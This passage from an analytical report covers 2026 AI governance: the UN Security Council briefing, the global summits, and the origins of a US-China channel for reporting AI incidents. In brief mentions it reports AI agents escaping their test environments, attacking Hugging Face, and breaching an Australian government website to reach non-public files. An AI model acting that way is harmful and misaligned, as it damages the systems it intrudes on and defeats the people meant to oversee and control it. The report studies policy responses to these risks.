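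Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said laboratories in San Francisco shouldn't make the most important decisions alone. Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, went further than either. He wanted governments to license the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

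Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that his company had used AI to defend itself against an attack. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the company chose a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. The incident is hard to explain as a contest between two nations, since an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face and a Chinese company's model helped to stop them.

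The member states disagreed about what followed:

- France said that AI's abilities should grow only as fast as people's capacity to understand, assess and control the risks. Barrot wanted common rules within the UN.
- Britain wanted rigorous tests, openness from companies and eventually a single set of global principles and standards.
- The United States rejected a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted international bodies to share good practice and help countries build their own expertise.
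- China called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and gave development and security equal importance.
- Russia wanted people to stay in control of AI, but with each state deciding on the controls for itself. It said that any talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, is the source for the French and Russian positions. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's attitude even with Xi Jinping's. The contrast is real, but the United States wasn't quite alone, because Russia also preferred national rules.

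Kratsios and Barrot agreed that AI is poorly understood but disagreed about who should wait. Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and would hold back regulators, while Barrot's answer was to slow the technology.

Miliband and Kratsios also appealed to the interests of their own citizens, which led Miliband toward global standards and Kratsios away from them. Miliband spoke of "the first duty of government to protect our people" and concluded that states had to act together. Kratsios said that Americans' representatives would regulate on Americans' behalf, and MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes him telling other governments, "You should do the same for your people."

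A Council briefing consists of speeches without a vote, so nobody had to accept or veto Amodei's list. A binding decision would need the consent of the United States and China because both are permanent members. Later that week, the two countries agreed outside the UN on a narrow channel for reporting AI incidents.

### Countries outside the contest

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America complain instead that they have too little AI. Guterres told another Council debate in November 2026 that developing countries had had little influence over technologies that would shape their economies. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* quotes his warning that "we cannot allow an AI divide to instigate other types of divides". He also pointed to the demand for energy, water and minerals, which is already creating tension within and between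 countries.

A focus on extinction can hurt these countries if it draws attention away from problems that already affect them. Some people in rich countries share this objection. During the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, argued that an old person who lost health care because of a faulty algorithm would also consider the harm existential. Rules written to prevent catastrophe may also entrench the countries that already lead in AI, as Hobson and Corry's criticism of existential security suggests.

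China has taken up the complaint. In December 2024 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that a small number of countries shouldn't decide how the world governs AI. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reports that he also opposed discriminatory barriers that keep countries, especially developing ones, from using new technology. This principle served China's interests, because the United States was restricting its access to advanced chips. Fu also tied AI to the UN's development goals in a speech to a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI skills and resources (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026).

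The United States makes a rival offer. In June 2026 it presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting in Washington and urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Poorer countries can therefore hear from both powers that AI will bring growth, and neither power has much reason to weaken its offer by raising the risk of extinction.

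The reply to the complaint is that a catastrophe would hit these countries too, and population figures support this. About five in six people live in the developing world. The measure in the earlier example, which cuts the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, would save about 145,000 lives in expectation in India, over four times the 34,000 it would save in the United States. Yet the declaration from the summit India hosted never mentions risk.

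India's priorities can still make sense, because the measure would mostly have to restrain companies in other countries, and India can't order them to stop. It can improve access to AI at home, and better medicine or farming might save Indian lives much sooner. But India does have some influence over the danger, since it has a vast market for AI and can require safety tests as a condition of doing business there.

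Access and safety also overlap more than either side of this argument tends to admit. Hugging Face was able to defend itself because it could get a capable model with few restrictions, and a ministry in a poor country might need one to defend itself too. Companies restrict such models because criminals might also want them. The danger also isn't confined to the countries that build AI. On the day of the September briefing, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website and reached non-public files.

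In November, Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, called for both the "democratic, inclusive and equitable development" of new technologies and human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports that he also wanted states never to use AI to target each other's nuclear command systems. The ozone treaty combined similar demands for fairness and restraint by giving poor countries money and extra time to comply. An AI agreement could offer countries access to models or computing power in return for accepting limits, but none of the four summits attempted this.

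### Framing, governments and hosts

The summits differed in too many ways for the table to show that governments weakened their commitments because they stopped talking about catastrophe. Each summit had a different host, and the host chooses the theme and oversees the drafting. Britain wanted a meeting about safety, France wanted investment and a larger role for Europe in AI, and India wanted wider access. The name also changed, from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit to AI Impact Summit.

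The American election helps explain why the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, but probably not the words missing from it. Trump had been in office for three weeks, and France had chosen its themes well before that. His administration later accepted the New Delhi text, which mentioned catastrophe no more than the Paris one did. The United States seems to have treated the two differently because the Paris statement endorsed UN governance processes and stressed sustainability and inequality, while the New Delhi text praised "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

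It is similarly unclear whether the Bletchley declaration led to Britain's institute. The institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI that the British government had created before it invited anyone to Bletchley. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was worried enough about the danger to pay for research in Britain and host an international summit. His concern may explain both the institute and the declaration, with neither causing the other.

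France offers the clearest comparison over time, because Emmanuel Macron was president and Barrot foreign minister throughout. In February 2025 their government hosted a summit whose statement did not mention catastrophe. In September 2026 it brought loss of control over AI before the Security Council, and Barrot cited that summer's incidents as the reason. The forum had also changed. The Council deals with threats to peace, so France had to present AI as one to justify the meeting. Still, the framing seems to have followed events more than it influenced them.

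Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is a group of major economies, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, that works by consensus, so the United States could block the global standards Miliband wants. If the members did agree to those standards, it would be worth looking for a deadline for governments to act and someone with the right to check that they had, both of which have been missing since Bletchley.

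## What brought the United States and China to talks on AI incidents?

On 25 September 2026, two days after the Security Council met to discuss loss of control of AI, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for dealing with serious incidents. President Trump had said that beating China mattered most in AI.

The agreement has three plausible explanations. The two governments may have become afraid of a shared danger after AI agents broke out of their test environments that summer. They may only have wanted to avoid mistaking each other's accidents for attacks. Or AI may have been a small part of a trade bargain.

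### The first talks and how they lapsed

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and met in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to the US government's Sandia National Laboratories in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

One problem was that the United States sent technical experts to discuss military uses of AI, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two sides also wanted different things. China seemed to treat the talks mainly as a way to steady its relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas American officials saw them as a specialized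 channel for managing national security risks.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the 2026 talks was Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of US president two months later.

### Alarm over Mythos

The incoming Trump team hadn't seemed very interested in continuing the dialogue, a person who had urged it to do so told The Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public so that hackers couldn't exploit it. Officials told The Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, about reviving talks on an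 emergency channel.

Chinese and American officials may have been alarmed about different things. The Chinese could have worried that an American company now had a powerful tool for breaking into Chinese networks, while the Americans could have worried that criminals would get hold of it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, stressed the second worry when he said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

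Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries should work together so that AI served "the common welfare of the international community" (Gong, 2026, *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*). Guo emphasized spreading the benefits of AI, whereas Bessent had described it as a danger to be contained.

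Neither government trusted the other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman said that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". By 22 July, Reuters was reporting that official talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, with Bessent leading for the United States. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relays the report and quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who expected the first meeting to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

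### One agreement, two descriptions

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They set up the AI dialogue there within the existing system for trade consultations and held its first session, according to Chinese commerce ministry statements in two Global Times articles, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) and *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry counted the consensus on AI among the results of the trade talks. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats.

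Xi then met Trump at the White House. The White House's account is a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it describes a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. A day later, China's foreign ministry published the same two items in an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs.

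The governments agreed on those two items but described them differently:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence, though Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |
| Place of the dialogue | A separate US-China dialogue | Part of the trade consultations (commerce ministry), or an intergovernmental dialogue (foreign ministry) |
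| Relation to global rules | Must not "drift toward global governance" | An "important pathway" for global AI, with the United Nations at the centre |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent, speaking on television) | AI always under human control, with no mention of military systems |

The disagreement over the name is minor, but it is a reason to be cautious when one side announces what both have agreed. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, but Mint reports that China neither confirmed nor denied this.

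The two governments disagree more seriously about global rules. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control" within days of the summit, according to Stan. Guo told reporters on 28 September that the dialogue was part of a route to fairer global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing's talk of shared risks also suited its national interest, because it wants the UN to have a bigger role and the United States a smaller one.

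Trump did not present the agreement as a step towards slower development. "The United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," he told reporters the day after the White House published its account. He said the United States led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### Warnings and chip restrictions in November

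Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. He warned against illusions about their differences.

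China's main complaint that month was about economic restrictions. He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about them in a video call with Bessent on 6 November. The state news agency Xinhua's short account of the call, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI. Ten days after the call, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again.

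The earlier controls mainly limited the chips that American companies could sell to China. The most advanced one China could buy, under licence, was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as the company's second tier. Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad, which the rules of 16 November restrict. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that Bessent's department had helped draft the latest curbs. Bessent was also the official in charge of talking to China about AI risks.

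Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control at all times. The article also reports China's objections to the chip rules. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Euronews contrasted the two positions in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

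### Two claims made after Shenzhen

The most notable news came from American officials after they got home. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred only to "major" military actions.

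It matters which he meant, because a general could satisfy a rule about major operations by approving a campaign and letting AI pick the targets, whereas a rule about every decision would require a person to confirm each strike. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises this question and notes that China's account of the meeting contains no specific limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, no written statement from the summit includes the agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. If Bessent's version is right, the agreement goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, though Biden's and Xi's governments did publish that statement.

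Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China. Trump gave no details or date. At the same press conference, he repeated his claim that whoever wins at AI wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

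American politics may explain the change in language better than Chinese persuasion does. Trump's party had just suffered losses in the midterm elections, voters in both parties had turned against unrestrained data centre construction, and he had replaced the White House cyber director over a series of technical outages. He therefore had domestic reasons to sound careful about AI, regardless of what Xi said to him.

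It's unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but the leaders didn't mention a separate session in their reported remarks, and no English-language report of one seems to have appeared in the days after the summit. The two ministers may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the session. If so, the only results they have published are Bessent's remarks about military AI.

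### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When talks should start | What they should cover | How governments should describe them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after the agent incidents | After July 2026 | Testing and control of advanced models, perhaps limits on them | A danger to everyone, including from a country's own systems |
| Fear of mistaking an accident for an attack | Once AI could carry out serious cyberattacks | Warnings, and little else | Incidents and misunderstandings |
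| A bargain tied to trade | Around tariff deadlines and leaders' meetings | Whatever is cheap to concede, in return for something on tariffs or chips | One item among many in good relations |

### Did the agent incidents cause the talks?

The incidents came too late to have started the talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold them, and officials were discussing an emergency channel before the two leaders met. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Australia disclosed the intrusion into one of its government websites in September, when preparations for the summit were almost complete.

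The incidents may still have changed the agenda. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. After the September summit, he added uncontrollable autonomous agents to the threats the dialogue might cover, according to Yeni Şafak, and in November he added testing before release. Experts also linked the incidents to the talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote on 3 September that it was remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied. The change in Bessent's language is only suggestive, because short news reports leave out much of what an official says, and he may have had runaway agents in mind all along.

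A broader version of this explanation fits the dates better. Mythos frightened officials before the Beijing summit, and an administration that had shown little interest in talks with China then wanted them. A new danger seems to have changed what the government saw as its own interest, as new evidence did in the ozone negotiations. But officials who feared losing control of advanced AI would have reason to discuss slowing it down, and Trump publicly refused to.

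### An accident that looks like an attack

The second explanation fits the channel itself best. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent said he wanted to prevent a misunderstanding. Scholars at Tsinghua University had the same worry. A text from the university's security centre, Tsinghua CISS, describes this risk in cyber incidents, and Xiao adds that because AI systems act so fast, officials would have less time to find out what had happened. In September the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which serves the same purpose.

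The explanation also accounts for the combination of talks and chip restrictions, which otherwise looks contradictory. A warning channel does not reduce the American lead, so a government can open one while trying to widen that lead. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants both countries to manage the risks while the United States keeps its advantage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent from China shuts down an American hospital's network, and officials in Washington see a 30 percent chance that Beijing ordered it. Beijing would send a warning after 80 percent of real accidents, but would also falsely report an accident after 40 percent of attacks to avoid retaliation. A warning would then lower the American estimate to about 18 percent, while silence would raise it to 56 percent.

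A channel can do harm if it fails, because each side comes to expect a warning and takes silence as a sign of guilt. It also depends on companies reporting accidents to their governments. If developers told the Chinese government about only half of their accidents, Beijing would send warnings after 40 percent of accidents, the same share as after attacks, and Washington could not use a warning to tell one from the other. This is why Triolo told VOA that both governments first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents.

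Fear of misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the talks, because it gives no reason to exchange methods for testing models and should have made the governments hurry. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Two governments that really feared an accidental war would presumably want to know whom to call, though officials may have settled these questions in private.

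### A price in a trade bargain?

Much of the setting suggests that trade brought the two countries to talks on AI incidents. Finance and trade officials ran the talks, and China's commerce ministry announced their outcome. The White House announced the AI channel in the same document as China's plan to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years. The two leaders also extended their tariff truce by two months, to 10 January.

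There is little evidence for the strongest form of a trade bargain, in which China would cooperate on AI safety in return for access to chips. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI. Both governments had been thinking about chip controls all year. Fudan University describes close Chinese attention before the Beijing summit to any signals about the controls, and to whether Nvidia's chief executive would join Trump's delegation. That attention has not led to any known exchange of chip access for safety cooperation.

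A weaker version of this explanation is that AI was an agreeable topic to announce. Both presidents wanted a friendly summit, and a dialogue requires little of either. China also had a reason to stay on good terms with Trump even after the November rules. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Beijing sees him as its best hope of stopping controls from escalating further.

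The dates don't help decide between this explanation and the others. Each public step on AI came at or near a leaders' meeting, but most agreements between rivals are timed that way because a summit gives officials a deadline. The choice of negotiators may also have been practical, since Bessent and He already met regularly and the officials who had run the Geneva talks were gone.

Trade therefore probably explains who held the talks and when they announced results better than it explains why they discussed AI incidents. The alarm over Mythos and the fear of misreading an attack are more likely reasons for that choice of subject. These conclusions are uncertain because neither government has published its internal discussions.

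### Pressure from the companies

Staff and executives of AI companies also pressed for restraint, including through a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but there is little sign that this pressure brought the governments together. No known American or Chinese statement about the dialogue mentions the pace of development, and Trump's remark about brakes was a plain refusal to slow down. Bessent argued for speed, saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

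The most direct appeal to governments also came late. On 23 September, Amodei asked the Security Council for international incident reporting as Bessent and He were finishing talks at which the United States had proposed an alert system. On 22 November, three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA.

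Companies seem to have had more influence by revealing information about their systems than by making requests. Officials reacted to Mythos because Anthropic had shown what the model could do and kept it from the public. If Anthropic had released the model quietly or hidden it, the same discussions might not have followed. The letter may have influenced Trump's talk of guardrails by affecting American opinion, but showing that would require evidence from inside the White House.

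### What remains unsettled

Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed this out the day after the announcement, and Bessent's speech didn't define the term. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo expects a warning when an agent gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks the leaders themselves should talk quickly if nuclear command systems are affected.

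The threshold the governments choose for reporting incidents would also help to explain why the channel exists. In the Hugging Face attack, an American company's AI agents attacked another American company. If the United States would have to tell China about a case like that, the governments are treating loss of control as a shared danger wherever it happens. If they report only incidents that reach the other country's networks, they are mainly trying to avoid a misunderstanding.

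What a government must do after a warning is just as unclear. It might have to switch off the system, share technical records, or only confirm that it did not order an attack. Each response would reveal a different amount of secret information, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect that information. They also have to decide who responds to warnings. Triolo suggests technical staff at existing safety institutes or new regulators, but the American centre also assesses Chinese models for weaknesses.

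Brookings lists questions that go beyond the channel: the treatment of open-source models, China's access to American models, and the dialogue's relation to chip controls. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said in a discussion reported by VOA that the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

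If the trade truce lapses on 10 January, what happens to the AI talks could show why each government wants them. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, although climate change was as dangerous as before. A similar suspension of the AI talks would suggest that China values them mainly as part of the wider relationship. If both governments instead keep the channel working through a trade war, they probably want it to reduce the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack, which grows when relations are bad.
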